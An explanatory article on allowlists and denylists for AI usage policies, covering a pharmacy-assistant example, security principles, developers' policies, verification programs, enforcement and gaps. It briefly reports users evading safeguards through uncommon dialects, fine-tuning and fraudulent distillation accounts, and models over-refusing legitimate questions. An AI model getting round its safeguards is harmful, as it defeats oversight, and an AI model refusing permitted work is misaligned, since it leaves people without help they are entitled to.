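# Allowlists and denylists for specifying what general-purpose AI may do

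## What are allowlists and denylists, and how do they differ?

An allowlist names what is permitted and forbids everything else, while a denylist names what is forbidden and permits everything else. Administrators have long used both in computer security to decide which programs may run on a machine or which traffic may enter a network. Anyone who sets rules for artificial intelligence faces the same choice. A company that offers an AI model, for example, can list the permitted uses and forbid the rest, or list the prohibited uses and permit the rest.

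Allowlists and denylists differ in their default, the rule for a case that no list mentions. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a programming guide, defines both lists by their defaults and calls them "opposites, but not exact opposites". (Older texts use "whitelist" and "blacklist", but the US standards agency NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have since adopted the newer words.) The default hardly matters for a product with a handful of functions, but it matters a great deal for general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for, so no list will cover much of what people might ask of it.

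### A pharmacy chain's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that the chain rents from an AI developer, so behind the chain's logo sits a system that can also debug software and draft contracts. The chain's compliance officer could write an allowlist of three lines:

1. Answer questions about branches, opening hours and stock.
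2. Take and track orders for repeat prescriptions.
3. Explain the printed leaflet of any medicine the chain sells.

Or the officer could write a denylist of three lines:

1. Do not diagnose an illness or recommend a prescription medicine.
2. Do not help anyone misuse a medicine or harm a person with one.
3. Do not disclose one customer's records to another.

Six requests then arrive.

| Request | Under the allowlist | Under the denylist |
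|---|---|---|
| Is the station branch open on Sunday? | Permitted (line 1) | Permitted |
| Please reorder my blood-pressure tablets. | Permitted (line 2) | Permitted |
| What did my neighbour collect last week? | Forbidden | Forbidden (line 3) |
| What happens if someone takes more paracetamol than the leaflet advises? | Permitted (line 3) | Depends on why the customer asks (line 2) |
| My toddler has swallowed a button battery. What do I do? | Forbidden | Permitted |
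| Write a text message that looks as if this pharmacy sent it and asks for card details. | Forbidden | Permitted |

Neither list covers the parent's question about the battery or the request for a fraudulent message. The assistant refuses both under the allowlist and helps with both under the denylist. The officer can add a line about emergencies and another about fraud, but later customers will ask for other things that the lists don't cover.

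The paracetamol question poses a different problem because both lists may cover it. A longer list would not settle the matter, since somebody still has to judge whether the customer is a worried parent or a person in danger.

### When the two lists agree

Let X be the set of all possible requests. An allowlist A permits the requests in A and forbids the rest of X. A denylist D forbids the requests in D and permits the rest, which is X \ D (X minus D). The two lists give the same answer to every request exactly when

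A = X \ D

or in other words when every possible request is on one list or the other and none is on both.

In set theory terms, allowlists and denylists are equivalent, because any allowlist permits the same things as a denylist of everything else in X. But to write that denylist, the author must know everything that X contains.

Say the author knows only a part of X, call it K, and sorts every request in K correctly onto A or D. The allowlist permits A. The denylist permits X \ D, which now comes to

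A ∪ (X \ K)

that is, everything in A together with everything the author never thought of. The lists agree on all of K and disagree on all of X \ K. The two policies are therefore equivalent only if K = X, and they stay equivalent only if X does not grow afterwards. CodePath has a toy version. A programmer faces six options, wants three of them, and gets the same result whether she permits those three or forbids the others. Later a seventh option appears, which happens to be dangerous. The denylist lets it in and the allowlist keeps it out, though nobody has edited either.

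An author can also avoid the problem by writing "do nothing except the following three things". This rule is worded as a prohibition, but it is an allowlist because it forbids whatever it does not mention. Whether a rule is an allowlist or a denylist depends on its default for unlisted actions, regardless of its grammar.

General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Customers type free text, so nobody can survey X in advance. X also grows whenever the developer swaps in a more capable model, because requests the old one would have handled badly become real uses. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether single-purpose assistants refuse requests outside their purpose. They judged it infeasible to test every such request, so they used a sample of 3,351 exam questions from many subjects.

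CodePath's advice is to prefer an allowlist whenever one can enumerate the legitimate values, and to fall back on a denylist when the good values are open-ended, with free-form text as its example. Taken literally, that would rule out an allowlist for the pharmacy too, since its customers also type whatever they like. What the officer counted, though, was purposes. Each line of the pharmacy's allowlist covers an unlimited number of sentences, and the list works only as well as someone, or some system, can tell which sentences belong under which line. (Whether tasks come apart cleanly enough for that is a question for later, and an awkward one for tasks such as translation, whose content can be almost anything.)

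### The two errors

If the author of a denylist forgets a harmful use, that use is allowed, because a denylist permits everything not on it. An allowlist blocks everything not on it, including any useful request its author forgot.

This holds only for gaps. Entries that are too broad cause the opposite error. If the officer shortened line 3 of the allowlist to "answer questions about medicines", it would allow requests for help with poisoning someone. A denylist line against "discussing harm from medicines" would block ordinary questions about side effects. Whether a list is safe or useful therefore depends on how its entries are worded, as well as on its format.

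MITRE's public register of software weaknesses lists the first error as *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*. One of the entry's examples is a filter meant to stop attackers from planting code in a website by removing the word "script" from whatever users submit. The filter checks only for lower-case letters, so an attacker can get past it with capitals. Another is a text-generation service for language models whose denylist omitted the backslash, which separates folders on Windows, so attackers could delete files of their choosing. According to MITRE, such lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. The pharmacy's denylist is similar, because it covers what pharmacists worried about before they had an assistant, which did not include forged text messages.

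Lei and colleagues measured both errors on the same systems. They used written instructions to turn each of 20 openly downloadable models into 21 single-purpose assistants, then counted how many in-scope questions each model answered and how many off-topic ones it refused. On plain English questions that made no attempt to trick the model, Llama-3.1 (8B) answered 99.5% of the in-scope questions but refused only 25.5% of the off-topic ones. Mistral (24B) refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. The largest Qwen-3 model scored above 99% on both counts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. These were easy cases, however, because an exam question has little to do with a scheduling assistant's work. The case of the toddler's battery is harder because it is close to a pharmacy's business.

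Whether answering an off-topic question is an error depends on the list. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes harmful advice from advice that is merely out of scope. In its example, a user asks an assistant inside a clinical research platform which treatment to choose, though the assistant is there to answer questions about the software. The answer might be technically correct and still breach professional or regulatory limits. If the pharmacy's assistant helps a customer with algebra homework, it breaches no such limits. The denylist allows this help, but the allowlist makes it a failure. Lei and colleagues hold that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that its other safeguards may fail too. That suspicion is reasonable when a system has been told to refuse, but it doesn't justify giving that instruction.

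### Where the preference for allowlists comes from

Computer security has long favoured allowlists. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, including "fail-safe defaults", the principle that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who proposed it in 1965. Massacci reprints their reasoning in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*. Flaws are easier to notice when a mechanism grants permission, because they tend to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the mechanism works by exclusion, a flaw tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

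The argument applies fairly well to the pharmacy, because a customer who cannot reorder her tablets will ring the branch, but the fraudster with his new text message will not.

But the principle assumes that refusal is safe, and Massacci argues that this assumption belongs to systems that hand out information. If such a system refuses Alice a file, she is no worse off than before she asked. In a system that controls physical things, refusal can be dangerous. Massacci's most serious case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, but the software, acting on faulty sensor data, kept pushing the aircraft down. With the pharmacy's assistant, the parent with the battery is closer to the pilots' position than to Alice's, because a flat refusal wastes minutes. Even the everyday example in Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and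 Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* (2012), a shop's emergency exit, lets insiders out when there is a fire, though it keeps outsiders out at all times.

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005), the best-known polemic for allowlists, ranks "default permit" first and "enumerating badness" second. Its example of default permit is the early firewall, a filter between a private network and the internet. Administrators blocked a few services known to be risky and let everything else through, so they had to keep closing holes as new ones were discovered. Its example of enumerating badness is antivirus software. A typical package tracked more than 75,000 viruses, and hundreds of new threats appeared each month, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine. He argued that it made more sense to list the legitimate programs than the viruses.

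Ranum anticipated the objection that a large company cannot know every program its staff rely on. He replied that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing should not hold the title. This has some force as an answer to executives, but Ranum thereby concedes that an allowlist needs somebody who knows what belongs on it.

Programs and ports suit that method unusually well. A network port is a number between 0 and 65,535, so here X is fixed and fully known, and the only uncertainty is which ports will turn out to be dangerous. Programs are more numerous, but each is a definite object. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) defines both lists as lists of "discrete entities", such as applications, email addresses and port numbers. An administrator can identify a program by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed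 from the file's contents, which stays the same if the file is moved or renamed. Requests to an AI model have no similar identifier, because two customers who want the same thing will word it differently, and the hashes of their requests would differ too.

Allowlists take considerable upkeep even when they list discrete entities. A routine update changes a program's hash, so an approved program becomes an unknown one. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlists most strongly for high-risk machines, find them more practical where the workload is consistent, and consider them generally infeasible for home and small-office computers, which nobody manages centrally. They also describe a "graylist" of things that no one has yet judged benign or malicious, for which the software can stop and ask a person. The default can therefore be something other than allowing or refusing every unlisted request.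 The pharmacy could send such requests to a pharmacist on duty, which would help the parent and hinder the fraudster but would take up the pharmacist's time.

Ranum's arithmetic, in which good uses are fewer than bad ones, also depends on who writes the list. The pharmacy chain wants a few things from its assistant and could plausibly list them. The developer of the underlying model also serves law firms, schools and novelists, so its list of good uses would not be short.

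### What a list names, and whom it binds

Rules for AI systems can list uses ("ordering repeat prescriptions"), topics ("medicines") or actions ("open a customer's record"), and they often mix the three. The topic of medicines is a poor guide to harm because a worried parent and a poisoner might both ask about it. Where software acts through a fixed set of named commands, a list of actions can be almost as well defined as a list of network ports.

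*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tests safety by having an evaluator check a model's response against 11 "disallowed use cases", a denylist that mixes different kinds of entries. "Political campaigning" is a use in the ordinary sense, while "malware" is a kind of product and "adult content" a kind of material. "Illegal activity" is a catch-all clause, an entry that covers unnamed cases by a general test, so the list covers far more than the cases it names.

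The effect of a list also depends on whom it binds. Suppose the rule is "no diagnosis". If it applies to the pharmacy's customers, it is a term of service, and a customer who breaks it may lose their account. The AI developer could put the same rule in its contract with the chain, which would then have to keep its assistant from diagnosing. A legislature could impose it on the developer, who would answer to a regulator. Or an engineer could build it into the system through training, instructions or a filter, so that the system refuses requests for a diagnosis.

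Only the last version blocks requests as they are made. The others rely on people knowing the rule and someone checking afterwards, but their lists can be vaguer because a person or a court can interpret them. The parties' lists can also have different defaults. A developer can permit its business customers everything except a set of prohibited uses, while the pharmacy, one of those customers, can limit its own assistant to a three-line allowlist. Developers set out their rules in usage policies, which are binding terms on how others may use their models.

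## What do AI developers' policies list today?

Anyone who uses a model agrees to the developer's usage policy, whether they chat with the model directly or, like the pharmacy chain, build a product on it. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google policies in force in December 2026 are all denylists. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserve certain uses for approved customers, and their rules for those uses work more like allowlists.

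### Three policies in force

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, begins with almost 90 prohibitions that apply to every user. They are grouped under 15 headings, which include weapons, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content. They range from a narrow ban on hidden remote-access tools that alter a device's firmware to a catch-all ban on violating "any other applicable laws or regulations", whose scope changes whenever a legislature passes a new law.

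The policy's second part covers high-risk uses, which Anthropic permits on conditions. It names eleven areas in which a model's recommendation counts as high-risk, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with authority to change such a recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The user must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce it. If a model controls equipment that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle or a drug pump, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. The limits on its speed or dose must also not depend on the model. A short third part adds guidelines for particular products. For example, public-facing chatbots must disclose that they are AI.

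If the pharmacy's assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, then Anthropic's rules on phishing and impersonation prohibit the fraudulent text message that the compliance officer's denylist missed. The swallowed battery case is harder to classify. General first-aid information needs no review, but advice that interprets this child's symptoms probably counts as a medical recommendation, which a pharmacist would have to check before the parent saw it.

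OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are much shorter. OpenAI groups the prohibitions under protecting people, privacy, young people, people's control over their own lives, and the training of other models. Most entries are a few words long ("real money gambling", "academic dishonesty"), which leaves more to interpretation. Some entries are conditional. A company may offer a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence only if a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and nobody may automate high-stakes actions in areas such as housing or insurance without human review.

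Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and shorter still, with 20 entries under four headings. It doesn't mention weapons by name, but it forbids facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal activities. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The policy doesn't include a procedure for requesting an exception.

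None of the three states outright that everything else is allowed, but their restrictions apply only to the uses they describe, and Anthropic adds that its rules do not categorically exclude any industry. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for allowlists in the consumer terms of six services: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. They archived 21 documents as of 6 November 2025, and two annotators reviewed each service's terms using a 59-question codebook. They found no terms that specified exclusively permitted inputs or outputs, and none that limited the service's intended scope. All six services had prohibitions, and none clearly described what the service does.

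A list of permitted uses can also appear inside a denylist without changing the default. In its section on training other models, OpenAI permits customers to use its models for research, software development, evaluation and product development. A use isn't forbidden just because it is missing from that list, so a customer may still ask for help with a wedding speech.

Permission by default does not give users a right to the service, though. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied could change without notice. A business that builds on an unlisted use therefore depends on the developer continuing to allow it.

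### Uses that need approval first

Some entries on these denylists have exceptions for approved customers. Count each request together with the person who makes it, and let E be the set of approved exceptions, each of which pairs a particular customer with a particular use. With X as all possible requests and D as the denylist, the policy permits

(X \ D) ∪ E

Customers may not put the AI to a use on the denylist unless they are on the list of approved customers. Uses that are not on the denylist are still allowed, so the approvals make the denylist less restrictive but don't add anything it left out.

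Under a section of its policy called "OpenAI-approved use," OpenAI can grant a specific partner an exception to some restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The exception may require written terms, and it covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. The leading example is work in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, which the policy forbids without OpenAI's review and approval. Companies also need prior approval to resell direct access to the models, but not to build the models into their own applications. However, OpenAI did review customers' applications between 2020 and 2022.

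Users may be unable to find the approval process that a policy requires. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025 in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. OpenAI already required approval for national security and intelligence work, but they found no direct link to the review process. Security researchers and anyone with military funding had to guess whether their projects qualified.

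Anthropic's arrangement for cybersecurity is more elaborate because it combines a written policy with filters that block some requests as they arrive. The policy lets anyone test a computer system with its owner's permission. But a filter can't determine from a request to break into a server whether the owner agreed, so it blocks some work that the policy allows. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

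Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the filters for security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked. This is verified access, which allows approved users an otherwise restricted use on stated conditions. The program has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
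| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individual applicants need a government identity document and may need to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and attest to security controls, which get stricter with each tier. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Once Anthropic approves an organisation, it issues a grant. On the developer platform, the grant applies only to the workspaces that an administrator selects, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

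By default, the grant covers work on the organisation's own systems. Each service it sells to customers needs separate approval, and products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible. The usage policy still applies in full, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. In October, Anthropic explained why it might turn an applicant down. It considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

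A developer that knows who a user is must still classify that user's requests. Anthropic warns approved users that they may be refused or blocked on work their tier allows. Reviewing applications also takes staff time. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand is currently making Red Team reviews take longer. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no target time.

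The Anthropic policy also mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, which adjusts safeguards for approved users. Both programmes deal with work that is valuable or dangerous depending on who does it.

### How much the lists differ

The fullest comparison of usage policies covers them as they stood in the spring of 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, read the policies of 30 developers line by line and compiled a list of every distinct prohibited use, which came to 127 categories. Klyman then checked each policy against the full list, marking a category 1 if the policy named it in nearly identical language and 0 if it did not. A ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" counted once, as spam.

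Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127 categories, the most of any developer. OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and child abuse in 21. Only seven policies named weapons, and four named content that promotes eating disorders.

These counts measure how explicit a policy is, not how much it forbids. All 30 policies had a catch-all clause against content that violates the law, so a developer that never mentioned weapons had still forbidden illegal arms dealing. Its policy would not have prohibited a licensed manufacturer from designing a missile, because that is legal. The most important entries in a denylist with such a clause are therefore those that forbid legal activities.

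More policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman suggests this is because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. He may be right, but ordinary legal drafting could produce the same pattern. The legal catch-all already covers child sexual abuse material, whereas much misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

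Klyman also measured how similar each pair of policies was, using the share of the 127 categories that both named or both omitted. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against those of several other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service also distributes. Klyman concludes that Amazon would have to enforce several substantially different policies. But the score depends heavily on how many categories each policy names. The Technology Innovation Institute named six and Together named seven, so they could disagree on at most 13 and would score at least 114/127, or about 0.9, even if they had no prohibition in common. Anthropic named 69 categories, so it could score no higher than 64/127, or about 0.5, against the institute.

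Davidson and colleagues found similar variety among five developers in November 2025. They sorted the developers' terms into 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. All five developers prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned weapons. Anthropic's terms covered every category partly because the researchers started from those terms and took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI.

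Davidson and colleagues' more useful finding is that some entries prohibit legitimate research. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety purposes, and OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by their personal traits. Psychologists and social scientists routinely do both. Researchers who test whether a model's safeguards can be broken face a similar problem, because breaking them violates the policy. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit such work under ethical oversight, adding a whole profession to E in the notation above.

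### Why enforcement is weak

A developer can act only on the policy breaches it detects. Detection is easiest with a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes automated systems that scan traffic for policy violations, followed by manual checks on projects that keep looking suspicious. Anthropic can warn a user, slow or limit their access, or cut it off.

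Outsiders can't easily tell how many violations such monitoring catches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke its election rules. That is somewhat reassuring, but such an analysis counts only the violations it can detect. A request for a cheerful paragraph about a candidate looks the same whether it comes from a volunteer or from someone running a hundred fake accounts.

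Developers have published little about what they do when they find a violation. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten gave some high-level details of enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Users could also get around the technical safeguards, for instance by writing in an uncommon dialect or by further training a model through the developer's interface. Pandit and colleagues read the terms of six developers. None explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination, but all made users liable for outputs, even though users can't inspect the model that produces them.

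The image scandal around Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how little a written rule may achieve. Davidson and colleagues cite reports that users had made at least 20,000 sexualised images since 25 December 2025, many of them from photographs of real women. Others showed children. xAI's terms prohibited the images of children but had no specific entry on non-consensual intimate images of adults, and Grok produced both. Users, rather than xAI's own checks, seem to have raised the alarm.

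Enforcement is even weaker for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Developers instead attach usage rules to the licence. The licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023, includes a denylist. Klyman counted 44 prohibited uses in it, and more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the same licence. One clause forbids uses related to operating "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" that risk death or injury. The denylist doesn't define critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, so Klyman thinks the clause could plausibly cover a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands.

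It is doubtful that Meta could win such a case, because these licences rest on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all. Passing the rules on to later recipients is also a problem. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers "Model Derivatives" as well as Google's own health models, and it forbids users to let others break the rules. But according to a legal analysis that Klyman cites, the restrictions in one common family of open licences have little effect downstream, because the first recipient has no duty to enforce them against the next and the developer cannot sue the next recipient.

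Open-weight developers listed an average of 24.5 prohibited uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. Klyman offers several explanations. One is that many open-weight developers copy standard licences. Another is that adding a prohibition has little downside if the developer can't enforce it against individuals anyway.

The rules still have some effect, because companies have lawyers who will tell them to comply. Most individuals don't want to make prohibited content. The prohibitions are mainly for those who do, and they may not comply.

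### Intended uses that bind nobody

Some developers list the intended uses of a general-purpose model in its model card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities and limits. xAI's card for Grok-1, for example, lists question answering, information retrieval, creative writing and coding assistance. In its card for Phi-2, Microsoft recommends question-and-answer, chat and code formats, and says that adopting the model directly for production tasks without evaluation is out of scope.

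These look like allowlists, but they have no legal force. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, and that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to them. xAI released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence and Microsoft released Phi-2 under the MIT licence, neither of which restricts how people use the model. Someone could therefore use Grok-1 to control a greenhouse, which is not among the uses on its card, without breaching the licence. Even if xAI's list were binding, it would not be very restrictive, because "creative writing and coding assistance" covers many uses.

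### A customer that wanted no restrictions

Large customers can negotiate restrictions. Anthropic's policy lets the company adjust them for certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over whether a supplier may insist on keeping any limits.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, the Pentagon responded on 27 February 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The entry lists federal and defence contractors among those affected, so the designation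 reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing.

Anthropic forbids its other customers much more than these two uses. For example, they may not use Claude to develop weapons of any kind or for battlefield management. OpenAI's current policy addresses the same two subjects. It requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force, and it refers to prohibitions on using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

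In court the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The concern is understandable. A contract clause can't stop a military operation, but a supplier that trains and updates a model might build the clause into it, and the customer could find out at a bad moment. Legitimacy is also a concern, since, as Klyman observes, nobody elected technology companies to decide what uses of AI are acceptable. This objection is especially strong when the customer is an elected government with its own laws to follow.

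On the other side, a company that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee everything a military might do with it, and a denylist can hardly be shorter than two prohibitions. A government that finds them intolerable can choose another supplier. Anthropic also had a constitutional argument, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

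The Pentagon did better on appeal, where a federal court upheld its designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. That reasoning is awkward for suppliers, because they would rely on the same influence to enforce a prohibition. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

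## What does a list of prohibited uses leave open?

A denylist permits whatever its authors failed to think of, and with a general-purpose model that remainder keeps growing. Let N be the new uses that a more capable model makes possible. With X as all the earlier requests and D as the denylist, the policy now permits

(X \ D) ∪ (N \ D)

When a new model is released, a denylist still permits the uses it permitted before, along with any uses the new model makes possible that no entry covers. Those new uses stay permitted until someone adds an entry prohibiting them.

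The pharmacy's compliance officer wrote a denylist that was sensible for an assistant that could only read text. Suppose the pharmacy then upgrades the assistant to read photographs. One customer sends a picture of a loose tablet and asks what it is. Another sends a picture of a rash, which the denylist covers because line 1 forbids diagnosis. A third photographs a stranger in the queue and asks for her name. The denylist allows the assistant to answer, because line 3 protects only customers' records, which don't include a photograph of a stranger's face.

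How much of N the old entries catch depends on their wording. A ban on fraud covers frauds that use techniques nobody had invented when the ban took effect. A ban on a particular technique or product does not. OpenAI's changelog has an early example of the second sort: in February 2021 the company clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. (Lawmakers who ban drugs one compound at a time have the same trouble.)

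Speed matters too. Say r new uses appear each year, a share h of them is harmful and unlisted, and the developer takes T years on average to add an entry. Once additions keep pace with arrivals, the number of harmful uses standing open at any moment is

r × h × T

If 1,000 new uses appear each year, 1% of them are harmful, and the developer takes six months to prohibit each harmful use, then on average five harmful uses are missing from the list at any time. If models improve faster and new uses appear at twice the rate, the developer has to list each harmful use in three months to keep that number at five.

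### What OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after the company began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, its text-generating model, in June 2020. OpenAI had spent years studying disinformation, so it first aimed its rules and detection tools at risks such as misleading political content, along with malware written by Codex, its programming model. It later stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

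OpenAI concedes that it took longer to deal with some of this misuse because it had no clear policy on the subject. It had also wrongly expected misuse to involve long misleading articles, like those people wrote for earlier influence operations, so it capped the length of GPT-3's outputs. A pilot study then suggested that the caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

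This is good evidence that the mechanism is real but weak evidence about its size, because OpenAI published no breakdown of the cases. OpenAI also groups uses it never anticipated with uses it expected to be rare, and only the unanticipated uses are gaps in a list.

### How long the gaps lasted

Three subjects have since become prominent in usage policies: cyberattacks, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and agents (AI systems that operate software or websites for a user). The table compares the date of each specific rule with that of whatever came before it.

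| Subject | What already applied | Later, more specific rule | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (Anthropic) | Bans on malware and unauthorised access, September 2023 | Separate section, September 2025 | 24 |
| Agents (Anthropic) | General prohibitions, when Claude began operating computers in October 2024 | Guidelines on agentic use, September 2025 | 11 |
| Agents (OpenAI) | General prohibitions and product guidance, July 2025 | Rule on "high-stakes decisions" extended to "actions", November 2026 | 16 |
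| Distillation (OpenAI) | Ban in the business terms, August 2023 | Separate section of the usage policy, November 2026 | 39 |

In all four cases, part of the subject was already prohibited during these intervals. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade malware and breaking into computer systems. The June 2024 version listed hacking under privacy. Anthropic now gives the subject its own heading with eight entries, including one on automated tools for compromising many systems at once. The added detail names more attacks, but it also protects some legitimate work by exempting authorised security testing.

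Distillation is a similar case. Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade using prompts and results to train an AI model, and OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) forbade using outputs to develop competing ones. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the new section a clarification of existing restrictions. That is fair, but a contractor who used an OpenAI model only to grade a rival model's answers might previously have argued that this was not developing a model. The new section lists scores, rankings and corrections, and it applies even to people who never train anything themselves.

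The older ban on distillation failed because people broke it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating terms already in force. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Users who want a new capability can find it in a day, whereas the revisions in the table took 11 to 39 months.

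A developer can write a rule for a new capability in time when it is planning that capability itself. OpenAI added information on code generation to its guidelines on 4 August 2021, days before it opened Codex to outside developers. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) is dated 17 July 2025, the day the agent launched according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025). Most of that guidance applies existing rules on fraud, illegality and harm to the agent.

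Even so, the wording of the main policy was slower to change. In October 2025 OpenAI forbade automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. An agent that submits a benefits claim its user has already decided to make is not obviously making a decision. The November 2026 text refers to actions and explicitly includes transactions and submissions. The earlier wording probably left a gap, but it was narrow, and the product guidance had already ruled out automated stock trading.

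Anthropic's ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models is a clearer example of a gap, because the 2023 and 2024 policies contained no earlier version of it. Both protected "individuals" from harassment. Users could treat the models cruelly from the first day, but Anthropic only later came to think this worth forbidding.

Developers also remove entries. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited even honest advocacy for a political candidate or party. The current policy forbids deception in politics but not advocacy, so a volunteer may now ask Claude for a stump speech. The 2024 policy also contained an allowlist for police within its general denylist. It banned all official law enforcement applications except a short list, such as back-office work and finding missing persons, so it was unclear whether a detective could have a witness statement translated. The current policy instead lists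 what police may not do, including facial recognition and deciding whom to investigate, so the translation is now clearly allowed.

### What the lists have in common

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found little sign that developers had independently arrived at much the same prohibitions. Such agreement would have suggested that the lists were close to complete. The researchers collected 16 policies from nine developers, along with eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. They read every line by hand, without help from language models, and recorded each risk that a document named. They then merged different phrasings of the same risk, which left 314 specific risks, and grouped these from the bottom up into 45 broader categories.

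Only four of the 45 categories appear in every company's policies. Two concern privacy (unauthorised violations, and types of sensitive data), one is harassment, and the last is "other unlawful/criminal activities", a catch-all for activities the policies don't name.

Company policies agree less at finer levels of detail. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 forms, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. The researchers sorted the company policies into 13 sets, and unsafe autonomous operation appears in six of those sets, although all three governments had addressed it. No company mentioned harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had singled out.

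Zeng and colleagues found that in mid-2024 only Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly named non-consensual nudity among its prohibited uses. They suggest that developers of text-only models had less reason to mention it. That is plausible, but an omission that is harmless for a text model becomes serious once the same company's chatbot can edit photographs. Anthropic and OpenAI both name non-consensual intimate images now, and the EU has since banned apps made to create them.

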